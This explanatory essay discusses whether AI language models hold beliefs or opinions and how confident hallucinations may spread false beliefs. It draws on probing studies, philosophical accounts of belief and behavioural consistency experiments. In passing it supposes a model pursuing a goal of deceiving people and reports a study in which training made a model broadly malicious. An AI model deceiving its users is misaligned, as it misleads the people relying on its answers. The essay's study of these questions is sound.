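# Whether AI systems hold opinions, and how their unreliable answers affect what people believe

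## How chatbots produce answers, and the worry about public belief

A large language model ("model") is a program that developers train on text so that it can produce further text. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a product through which people converse with a model. Looking for information is among the most common uses of chatbots, according to *WildSEEK* (2026), a dataset of real information-seeking queries. Some of the answers people get are false, which raises the questions of whether models believe what they write or hold opinions on anything, and whether their errors leave the public with less accurate beliefs. Both questions are easier to think about with a rough picture of how a model produces an answer.

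### From text to answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before:

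P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the model should give most of the probability to "be". When it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, so that the same token would score higher next time. This procedure does not check whether sentences are true. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) point out in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that nobody consistently fact-checks the training text either, and it includes jokes, fiction and plain errors. The model still produces many true sentences because the training text on well-documented subjects is mostly true.

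Pretraining alone does not produce a model that answers questions. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this with the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?", sent to a model fresh from pretraining and to a later version of it. The first model just continues the text, because nothing has marked the message as one side of a conversation.

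In post-training, developers train the model further on sample questions with good responses, and then on human judgments of which answer is better. Commonly, people compare pairs of answers, a separate program (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Aalto University's *Large Language Models*, a set of course materials, notes that preferred answers are not necessarily correct. A rater who cannot check a date, for example, can only judge how the answer reads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an alternative for mathematics and code, in which developers reward answers that a program has verified, but most of what people ask a chatbot cannot be checked this way.

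Training is finished before a chat begins, so the model's weights stay fixed while the text it continues varies. This text is one long sequence containing the company's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. An instance is a model together with the text of one particular conversation. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question are using two instances, and what each of them typed earlier can change the reply. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the answer, and those steps become part of the text that the answer continues.

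The reply then appears token by token, usually with an element of chance. Suppose someone asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model assigns 0.6 to "1931", 0.3 to "1932" and 0.1 to "1913" (invented numbers, with each year treated as one token). The software draws from this distribution, so about three users in ten will read that the bridge opened in 1932. A setting known as temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they again add up to one:

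pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, the three years have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2, the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. When T is near zero, the model picks the most likely year almost every time, so its answers are consistent but can still be wrong. If the bridge actually opened in 1932, almost everyone who asks will get the wrong year.

Web search, built into major chatbots since 2024, adds another source of text. Roughly speaking, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, the software copies passages from the results into the conversation, and the model continues from them to write an answer with links. Search engines have moved in the same direction, and Google places a machine-written summary, AI Overview, above its ordinary results. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine and Maxwell, 2025) describes how users who once read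 one or several result pages to find information now receive a single synthesized answer. Search helps with recent events and gives readers sources to check. It also adds new sources of error, since the page may be wrong or the model may summarize a correct page inaccurately.

### The same tone for true and false

In the bridge example, "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1931" differ only in the year, so a reader cannot tell from the wording that one had twice the probability of the other. The same is true in real cases.

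In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond with the day and month only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A correct date would have had the same format, so a person who asked once could not have told whether the answer was right. The guessing became apparent only when the question was repeated. Researchers call such plausible but false statements "hallucinations", and Kalai and his co-authors attribute their persistence largely to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

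Chatbots generate phrases like "I'm not certain, but" by the same process as the rest of a reply, so researchers have to measure whether those phrases appear in the right places.

### The worry as an argument

Wachter and her co-authors give one of the more developed versions of this worry. They describe "careless speech" as answers that sound helpful and confident but contain small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or a slanted selection of information, and that over years wear down and homogenize what a society knows. This concerns them more than spectacular inventions, which readers may catch. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises a newer concern that, even if models hallucinate less than they did, people who trust them more are less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

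Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Models state falsehoods as confidently as truths.
2. Many people encounter those falsehoods.
3. People who encounter them tend to believe them.
4. The outcome is worse than what the same people would otherwise have read or heard.

The conclusion is that chatbots' errors make the public's beliefs less accurate. This doesn't follow from the first premise alone, which describes only the chatbots. If hardly anyone asks the questions that chatbots get wrong, or if readers disregard the answers, the public's beliefs stay the same. People who find the conclusion obvious have usually been thinking about the first premise, perhaps because anyone can confirm it by using a chatbot.

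If models flagged their unreliable answers, readers could discount those and keep the rest, and a fairly high error rate might do little damage. Under the first premise, models state every answer with the same confidence, so readers can't do this. That is a large part of why the third premise seems plausible.

The fourth premise is the one that most often goes missing. People had false beliefs before chatbots, and they got them from newspapers, relatives, search results and half-remembered lessons. Some arithmetic shows what the comparison involves. Let N people ask a question, let e be the share of chatbot answers that are false, and let b be the share of false answers that readers accept. Write e′ and b′ for the same two quantities in whatever source they would otherwise have used. The number of extra false beliefs is then

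N × (e·b − e′·b′)

The argument is about whether this number is positive and large. The formula also captures the Axios point, because e·b stays at 0.04 if errors fall from 10% to 5% of answers while acceptance rises from 40% to 80%.

Whether a chatbot seems to leave people better or worse informed can depend on how their beliefs are counted. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1,000 people each ask a chatbot a question, that it is wrong 10% of the time, and that they accept 80% of its answers, true or false. They form 80 false beliefs and 720 true ones. If ordinary searching would have been wrong 5% of the time, with 60% acceptance, they would have formed 30 false beliefs and 570 true ones. The chatbot produces more false beliefs and a lower share of correct ones (90% instead of 95%), but true beliefs minus false ones come to 640 instead of 540. If people would realistically not have asked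 anyone, the comparison is with forming no belief on the matter. It isn't clear that any one of these measures is the right one, and a study that reports only one has partly settled the question in advance.

The arithmetic also counts readers one at a time, so it leaves out the part of careless speech that concerns homogenization. A thousand people who all consult one model may share an error, whereas if they consulted different sources, their errors would differ and they could correct each other. Wachter and her co-authors concede that these harms are hard to quantify and measure. That is reasonable for slow and diffuse effects, but it leaves the fourth premise supported more by argument than by anything one could check.

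### Intended, seen, believed

Much of the public argument about AI and falsehood is about people who use AI to deceive, rather than chatbots that give wrong answers. The usual terms separate the two. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines misinformation as false information shared without intent to harm, and disinformation as false information knowingly shared to cause harm. Its third term, mal-information, covers genuine information shared to do damage, such as leaked private messages. Many researchers use "misinformation" more broadly, for any false or misleading content regardless of intent, with disinformation as the deliberate kind. The broad sense suits chatbots better because nobody has to decide what a model intended before calling its answer misinformation. The categories can also mix within a single answer. If a propagandist plants a false story on a website and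 a chatbot's search picks it up, the story began as disinformation, but the company that passes it on and the user who repeats it may mean no harm.

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, the best-known sceptical reply to the alarm, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) mostly discuss content that people make and spread. They argue that AI-made misinformation will have modest effects even if it becomes more plentiful, polished and personalised. One of their reasons is that misinformation does nothing until someone sees it, and human attention is limited. Another is that demand limits its consumption, since most people who read a lot of it go looking for it. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the unintended falsehoods of chatbots as a separate concern. They expect such errors to mislead some people with low online literacy, but they see no clear route from there to a significant risk for society.

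This reply's point about attention applies to chatbots, since a falsehood that a model would produce if asked has no effect if nobody asks. The point about demand applies much less well, because someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together and gets a wrong answer was looking for the truth. Simon and his co-authors were also writing in 2023, before search engines and chatbots had merged as much as they have now.

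People easily confuse three quantities in this dispute: how much false content exists, how much of it people see (exposure), and how much they believe. Each requires different evidence. An audit, in which researchers put chosen questions to a chatbot and grade the answers, shows that the chatbot can produce certain falsehoods, but not that anyone besides the researchers has read them. Measuring exposure requires records of what ordinary users ask and what answers they get. To measure belief, researchers need to ask the users, preferably before and after they read the answers, because people skim, doubt, check elsewhere and forget. Existence and exposure are closer for chatbots in one respect, since someone requested each answer and normally reads it, whereas a false post on social media may have no readers or ten million.

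### Why the model's own beliefs come into it

Calling the wrong birthday a lie implies that the model believed another date was right and meant to deceive, while calling it a mistake implies that the model believed the wrong date. Both descriptions require a belief, which is roughly a state of taking something to be true that also guides what its holder says and does. If the model has no such state, its answer is neither a lie nor a mistake. Wachter and her co-authors lean toward this view. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to whether it is true, and they regard even a model's correct answers as products of probability and human feedback, with no conception of truth behind them. Millière and Buckner warn against reaching this conclusion too quickly. The fact that a model learned by predicting tokens does not show that it only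 predicts tokens, just as a description of someone's schooling does not fully describe what goes on in their head. Philosophers still disagree about whether models have beliefs.

The person who reads the wrong birthday may not care whether the source lied, made an honest mistake or had no view about birthdays, because they end up with the same false belief in each case. Most of the four-premise argument therefore doesn't need a theory of machine belief.

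Still, I would not be safe to treat the two questions as entirely separate.

A model with something like a settled false belief would give nearly everyone the same wrong answer, however they phrased the question, and thousands of people could come to believe it. A model that guesses, as with the birthday, gives varying wrong answers, so anyone who asks twice can notice. The difference is larger for opinions, meaning stances on questions where informed people disagree, often because values are involved. An audit can't count wrong answers to these questions, so what matters is whether the model's stance is steady or shifts with the wording of the question and the person asking. A model with a steady stance may nudge all its users the same way.

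## What it would take for an AI system to hold a belief

*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quick argument that models have beliefs and rejects it as too simple. According to this argument, a model that can name the capital of France knows that the capital is Paris. Knowledge is a kind of belief, one that is true and especially well supported, so the model also believes that the capital is Paris. But anyone who doubts that models believe things will also doubt that they know things, except in the loose sense in which an encyclopedia "knows" the capital of France.

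A belief, unlike a stored sentence, guides what its holder says and does. An encyclopedia contains sentences about Paris, but it doesn't do anything that depends on their being true. People can also say things they don't believe. Someone who speaks no French can read a French sentence aloud from a phonetic script, and an actor can argue on stage for a view she doesn't hold. A model stores a great deal, produces sentences and plays characters on request, so its words alone don't show that it believes them.

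*Are language models rational?* adds that beliefs have a special standard of correctness, which is truth. A false belief is defective in a way that a false line in a play need not be. This is a problem for the claim that models have beliefs, even if their internal states are about the world. For example, if a state inside a model tracks what people write about the Great Wall of China, it works properly when it leads the model to repeat the myth that the Wall is visible from the Moon, whereas a belief with that content would be mistaken. Anyone who says a model has beliefs therefore has to show that it has states that count as mistaken when they don't match the world.

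### Four accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. The disagreement rarely matters in practice for people, because an ordinary person passes nearly every proposed test, but it matters for AI models because they pass only some of them.

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. If you believe there is milk in the fridge, you go to the fridge when you want milk, but the belief alone doesn't send you there. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it, along with your other beliefs, were true. A model would therefore need something like goals before it could have beliefs, and a single sentence it writes about milk is weak evidence of either.

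Interpretationism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also starts from behaviour. The interpreter assumes that the system is roughly rational, works out which beliefs and desires would make sense of what it does, and uses them to predict what it will do next. If this works well enough on sufficiently complex behaviour, the system has those beliefs, and its internal workings don't directly matter. This is probably the easiest standard for a chatbot to meet, provided that its behaviour is coherent enough to interpret.

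Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a believer has an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, a gigantic table of prepared replies could match a believer's conversation word for word and still have no beliefs. AI models suit this approach unusually well because researchers can read and change every number inside them.

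A fourth account holds that a system needs contact with the world to have beliefs. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) traces the idea that thinking requires sensing from Aristotle, who held that the soul never thinks without an image, to Aquinas and Hume. In the version most relevant here, a believer must be able to check its beliefs against something outside itself and revise them when they don't fit. On this account, a model that only ever receives text may have no beliefs, however well organized it is inside.

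### Goldstein and Levinstein's argument

Nearly every theory explains belief through some mix of inner representation and readiness to act, so Goldstein and Levinstein examine both. Their case comes to roughly this:

1. Models have internal states that represent the world.
2. Models have stable dispositions to act, which those representations and some set of goals would explain.
3. A system that meets both conditions has beliefs and desires.

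They think the evidence for the first premise is strong and leave the second open.

Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model received only sequences such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict some fact from a model's internal activity. The probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

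This might only show that the probes had learned Othello, because the model's activity could contain a record of the moves from which a powerful enough probe could compute the board. So the researchers edited the activity that seemed to represent a square, to change that square's colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model itself was using a representation of the board to choose moves.

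Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that models meet other conditions from the philosophical literature. Some theories require a representation to share the structure of what it represents, as a map does. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3, which was trained only on text, examples pairing the names of reddish colours with their numerical codes. It could then pair names and codes for blues. Other theories require a history of selection, such as evolution, that gives a state its function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a history, and they don't think it matters that training adjusts a model's weights deliberately while mutation is random.

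Critics of the first premise often object that a model trained only to predict words has no reason to represent anything else. The reply is that representing the world can help it predict words, just as knowing some physics would help someone guess the next line of a physics textbook.

Another objection is that a system that has never encountered a cat can't use words to refer to cats. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. One islander then invents a catapult and describes it. They argue that the octopus can't grasp what a catapult is because it has never seen anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they answer that cats affect models through the people who write about cats. They add that a capable enough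 reader could form hypotheses about whatever lay behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Many models also now take images as well as text.

The objection that models merely memorize is partly right. A small model trained on a kind of clock arithmetic began by memorizing, so it scored perfectly on the sums it had trained on and poorly on new ones. It learned a general method only later. Othello-GPT played equally well in a quarter of the possible games that had been left out of its training, which memory can't explain. But later work suggests that it chooses moves partly through thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein also concede that representation comes in degrees, so even a robot vacuum cleaner may have a little of it.

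I think they have the stronger argument here, but the premise establishes less than it may seem to. A system can represent something without taking it to be true, as people do when they imagine or suppose. The Othello case looks like belief because the model's moves depend on its representation of the board, so the case already relies on a point about action.

The evidence for the second premise has grown with coding agents, which are models connected to tools such as code editors and web browsers. An agent may split a task into steps, write code, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent thought the fault was in one file, found out otherwise and looked in another. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for hesitating to say this: the agent's goals come from the user's instructions, each session starts without memory of the last, and the agent's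 tendencies come from pretraining, post-training and the prompt, with no clear order among them. The first reason seems the weakest, since an employee who carries out someone else's plan still has beliefs about how it is going.

They think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that an AI system holds beliefs. A slight change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to say that the system has a view. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single agent with stable beliefs lies behind all the conversations and says whatever will please the user. These replies can't both be right about the same case. The second also needs evidence of the model's beliefs other than what it says, because otherwise any answer would be consistent with it.

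The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state counts as a belief only if its holder can change it in response to evidence. A model's weights stay fixed during a chat, so what it stores in them may not qualify. But its activity changes as new text comes in, so Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that it could still have momentary beliefs that respond to evidence.

### Shanahan's case for caution

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), Murray Shanahan questions the use of the word "belief" for AI systems. He thinks the word applies most naturally to embodied creatures, whose behaviour changes in response to what they find out about the world. A simple chatbot doesn't share surroundings with the person it talks to. You can ask it how to boil water, but not whether the particular pot on your stove is full.

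Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which only predicts text, from the system that developers build around it. Knowing that the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" are likely to be followed by "Burundi" is different from knowing where Burundi is. Only the whole system, including whatever means it has of finding things out, could qualify as having beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that the fact that a system is trained to predict text doesn't show that it lacks beliefs. They think this inference confuses the goal of a process with the means by which a system reaches it. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and people still ended up tracking the truth about many things because doing so was useful. A text predictor might come to track the truth for the same reason. This seems right about the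 bare model, but a system could represent many general facts accurately and still have no way to find out about a particular object in front of the user, such as a pot.

Shanahan concedes that the need for caution in saying an AI system has beliefs gradually lessens as developers add vision, the ability to retrieve web pages or run code, and eventually a body. Major chatbots already search the web, and many accept photographs. If a user sends a picture of a full pot, empties it and sends another, the chatbot's answer about whether the pot is full should change because the pot is now empty.

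How much this adds depends on the system. A chatbot that searches the web checks its words against other people's words, so the check fails if the page is wrong. But people also rely on others' words for most of what they believe, including where Burundi is. It seems to matter more whether the system gives up a claim when the evidence goes against it or merely adds a link to what it would have written anyway. Shanahan's aim was to remind readers how differently such systems work from people before anyone describes them in words that suggest otherwise, not to prove that they can't have beliefs.

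### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Economists sometimes use bets to find out what people believe. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This method doesn't suit a model, which can't collect the dollar and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for a model's beliefs, if it has any, in an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to determine what it writes. They set four criteria for such a tag, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

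Accuracy means that the tag should mostly be right where a capable model ought to be right. It should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false, because otherwise it could hardly help to explain why the model performs so well. But many other properties coincide with truth on a list of easy facts, such as being something that most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that did well on sentences of this sort. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth. The criterion also can't be applied to claims like "humans have free will", which have no agreed answer to compare with.

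Coherence concerns how the tags fit together. If p(A) is the degree of belief in A, from 0 to 1, the rules of probability require that

p(A) + p(not A) = 1 and p(A and B) ≤ p(A)

To be coherent, a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France" should assign about 0.1 to its negation. It should also assign the same probability to "Paris is in France and Proust was French" whichever half comes first. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should still add up to one. Coherence alone doesn't show that a model holds a belief, because a label it uses to mark what most Westerners believe might also be coherent.

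Uniformity means that a method of reading the tag should work across subjects, so a method learned from sentences about cities should also work on sentences about plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against this. The pattern that separated true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a requirement of convenience. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would fail it but would still, in some sense, have beliefs. I therefore count failing uniformity as weaker evidence against belief than failing the other three requirements.

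Use requires that the tag affect what the model does, in the way a belief would. Suppose that a model, asked what to take out in the rain, chooses an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple, and that researchers then alter its activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is tagged as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was relying on the tag. However, the effect of a belief depends on the goal. A model whose goal was to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs, but it would write very different things from an honest model.

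Herrmann and Levinstein say that models may have nothing that meets these criteria, and they think talk of models' beliefs would then be much less useful. They also leave open how stable a model's beliefs would have to be over time. Researchers have since run many related tests of models' behaviour and internal workings.

### Starting from the conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein take existing theories of belief and ask whether models meet the conditions those theories set. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this is the wrong place to start. Their *Going Whole Hog* (2025), as Goldstein and Levinstein summarize it, argues directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

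The direct approach has some merit, because people attributed beliefs to each other, largely based on what others said and did, long before anyone had a theory of representation. If a theory implied that a fluent, well-informed conversation partner had no beliefs, one might reasonably doubt the theory. The approach's weak point is that "answer" has more than one sense. An automated phone line answers questions about opening hours in one sense, but nobody infers that it has beliefs. If answering in the full sense means telling someone what you take to be true, a sceptic will deny that chatbots do it, and the argument becomes similar to the one about the capital of France.

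Fictionalists accept that people talk to chatbots as though chatbots meant what they say, and explain this as make-believe. Mallory (2023) holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of pretence that users play. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a similar claim about literal meaning in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions.

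People can learn a train time from a fiction, and *Chatbot apologies* (2025) explains how with the example of Orion's belt. There is no hunter in the sky, but a friend who tells you to look at his belt directs your eyes to real stars, and neither of you needs to think about the pretence. In the same way, users can treat a chatbot's words as assertions about the world and check or rely on them.

Fictionalism fits the way people already use many instruments, and Mallory explicitly draws the connection to scientific instruments. But it doesn't explain why the pretence works so well. Pretending that tea leaves make assertions doesn't give anyone reliable information. Something in the model must keep its output in line with the facts, and we still need to explain what that is.

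### Who would hold the belief

So far "the model" has meant whatever might have beliefs, but there are several candidates. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" so that he can ask what has them without first deciding whether they are real beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) address the same question in *Where is the Mind?*, with more attention to the models' internal workings.

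Chalmers rejects the trained model, the obvious candidate for holding beliefs, because a model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs would fit. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a single chat may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many chats at once.

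That points to the instance, which exists only within one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even if computers around the world take turns running it. Chalmers instead proposes the thread, which includes all the successive instances in a conversation, because a company can switch a conversation from one model to another partway through.

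Beckmann and Butlin think switching models brings in a new mind, if there are minds here at all. When Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before Claude had written the first word of that line. Beckmann and Butlin imagine the company swapping in another model just after the words "His hunger". The new model would continue the same text without the internal states that had been guiding it, including the plan to rhyme with "rabbit", and might finish the line with "habit" instead.

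Jonathan Birch denies that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to hold beliefs. He argues that little except the transcript carries over from one token to the next, so the persisting conversation partner is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism about characters. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. While an instance runs on one server, the system keeps results of its earlier processing and uses them to produce every new token. If the chat moves to another server, the same model can rebuild nearly identical results from the transcript.

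They then add personas, which they define as stable patterns of behaviour that amount to recognizable characters. Post-training deliberately produces one of these, the helpful assistant. One of their proposals is that a belief belongs to a persona within a single conversation, so a chatbot that drifts into a different character has been replaced by a different believer. Another is that all the conversations in which a model acts as the helpful assistant belong to one mind with many branches. In a small experiment with one model, they took a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine" and altered only the stored results of its own earlier turns. When asked who it was, the model gave that description ten times out of ten before the edit and called itself a "language model" ten times out of ten afterwards.

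Treating a model as one many-branched mind creates a problem when two users tell it conflicting news, because it then seems to believe both stories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that nothing one branch learns is available to the others. It may be better to attribute some beliefs to the whole model and others to a single conversation, since what the weights supply about Paris is available in every conversation, while what a user typed a minute ago is available in only one.

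### A flat Earth and a flight plan

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the Earth is round, then argues fluently that it is flat when told to play a flat-Earther. Throughout, it plans the user's flights correctly. A flight from London to New York proves little, because the distance is much the same on a globe and on the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre. Sydney to Santiago is a better test, because the distance is about 11,300 kilometres on a globe, while a straight line on the flat map is more than 25,000 kilometres long and crosses North America. Even while playing a flat-Earther, the chatbot routes this flight across the South Pacific.

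An interpretationist can easily explain why a chatbot would argue for a flat Earth when asked but plan a flight route for a round one. Beckmann and Butlin describe a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman on which chatbots want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to do what the prompt asks. If the chatbot has these desires and believes that the Earth is round, all its behaviour makes sense, including the speech. If it believed that the Earth was flat, we would expect it to plan the wrong route. On the dispositional account, the chatbot also believes that the Earth is round, as long as the flight plan counts for more than the speech. It should, because giving the speech was a way of doing what the user wanted.

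A representationalist will want to know whether anything inside the model changed when the role-play began. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied cases such as a model that plays Aristotle and denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. They used a truth probe, scaled so that 0 is the average reading for false sentences and 1 the average for true ones. Prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's readings. Even when the larger model was trained further on 300 in-character answers, the readings for the figure's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Training that made a model broadly malicious raised the readings for falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. The researchers grant that the probe may track something correlated with truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely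 a sentence is to appear.

That favours a single believer who is playing a part. But Beckmann and Butlin report work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal signal for truth did shift with the persona. If it shifted in our case, a representationalist would have to ask which signal the flight planner was using.

For someone who thinks belief requires contact with the world, it matters how the chatbot plans its routes. If it has only seen text, it may be repeating distances from airline timetables, which would again be storage. A better test would ask for a route between two points in the southern ocean that appear in no timetable. If the chatbot can also look up the winds, send the route to a flight simulator and revise it when the fuel runs out, Shanahan's reasons for caution weaken. A fictionalist can describe the whole episode as a pretence within a pretence, in which a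 make-believe assistant plays a flat-Earther. But the correct route still needs explaining, and the natural explanation is that the system uses a representation of a round Earth.

So I would say that this chatbot believes the Earth is round, at least in the modest sense that it has a steady representation of a round Earth and relies on it in tasks that depend on the Earth's shape. I would no longer say so if, after enough role-play or further training, it began to route the plane to Santiago over North America. Many claims can't be tested this way. When DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Adam Kalai's birthday, no other task depended on the date and the answer changed each time, so there is little reason to think it believed any of its guesses.

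## Tests of whether models behave as if they have beliefs

The flight plan was useful because it gave a second way to tell what shape the chatbot took the Earth to be. With more tasks that depend on the same assumption, researchers can check whether a single belief would explain all the answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) did this with nine models of very different ability.

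### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder chose three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions on which a model has some evidence but can't be sure. In the first set, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

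The model answered 16 differently worded questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve included a rule for deciding: a minimum probability, a statement of how much worse one error was than the other, or a bet.

Different decision rules can have the same cut-off. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 60%, and is offered a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. Accepting gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the model should accept. The bet breaks even at the probability p for which 2p = 1 − p, which is 1/3, or about 33.3%. An instruction to screen anyone whose probability is at least 33.3% has the same cut-off, and so does an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless screening.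 If the model reports 60% but turns down the bet, its choice is inconsistent with its reported probability, at least if its only goal is to maximize its average points.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case had one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For the yes-or-no decisions, they related it to the model's answers like this:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

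Here a = 1 means that the model answers yes, and the logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds of a yes rise linearly with the log-odds that the model supposedly assigns to the event. β sets the slope, and α and β together set the cut-off, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. For the 2:1 bet, a model that follows the payoffs has its cut-off at z = 1/3. When z is 0.6, such a model accepts the bet 75% of the time if β is 1 and about 99% of the time if β is 4.

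The researchers fitted α and β on one group of cases. For new cases, they estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They required β to be positive, so that a higher z could never make a yes less likely. Without restrictions like this, the test would be too easy to pass. Wilder explains in a blog post that any behaviour looks rational if you attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to the system, and that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything.

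For the strongest models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time when the model's actual answers differed, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden number also explained 60% to 90% of the variance in these models' answers. Both results were much worse for weak models. Giving each case a second hidden number made no detectable difference. For the strongest models, the method still worked on a subject or type of rule that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

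Weaker models also showed framing effects. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent minimum probability. These effects nearly vanished in the strongest model. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. A stated probability is therefore a good guide to what such a model will do, but it may still be inaccurate, because a model's answers can be consistent with each other and wrong about the patients.

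The researchers also looked at whether beliefs belong to the whole model or to a single conversation, using two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per subject, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning and then give five probability estimates after each one. About half of the variation within a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the estimate. Two people who submit the same patient's details may therefore get different estimates because the model reasoned differently. Still, answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped predict answers that followed another. This fits the suggestion that some beliefs belong to the whole model and others to a single conversation.

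An interpretationist should count these results as strong evidence, since the experiment tests how well an attributed belief predicts behaviour. The results also support the dispositional account, although choosing "Accept the bet" from a menu is a limited kind of action. A representationalist learns less, because a table of prepared replies could give the same 16 answers and nobody looked inside the models for anything corresponding to z. The experiment leaves out what matters most to someone who thinks belief requires contact with the world, because the models got a fixed file on each patient and couldn't order a blood test.

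Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs. They also studied only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. It isn't obvious what single number would represent a belief about why the Roman Empire fell.

### Basic truths under pressure

That experiment didn't involve arguing with the models, but in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of things that almost everyone takes for granted.

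Sokol and colleagues define a core belief as one on which many others depend. If you learn that a friend has moved away from Germany, you only have to change one belief, but if you stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4, you would have to rethink counting, measuring and money. They therefore expect a core belief to persist even when its holder can't answer an argument against it.

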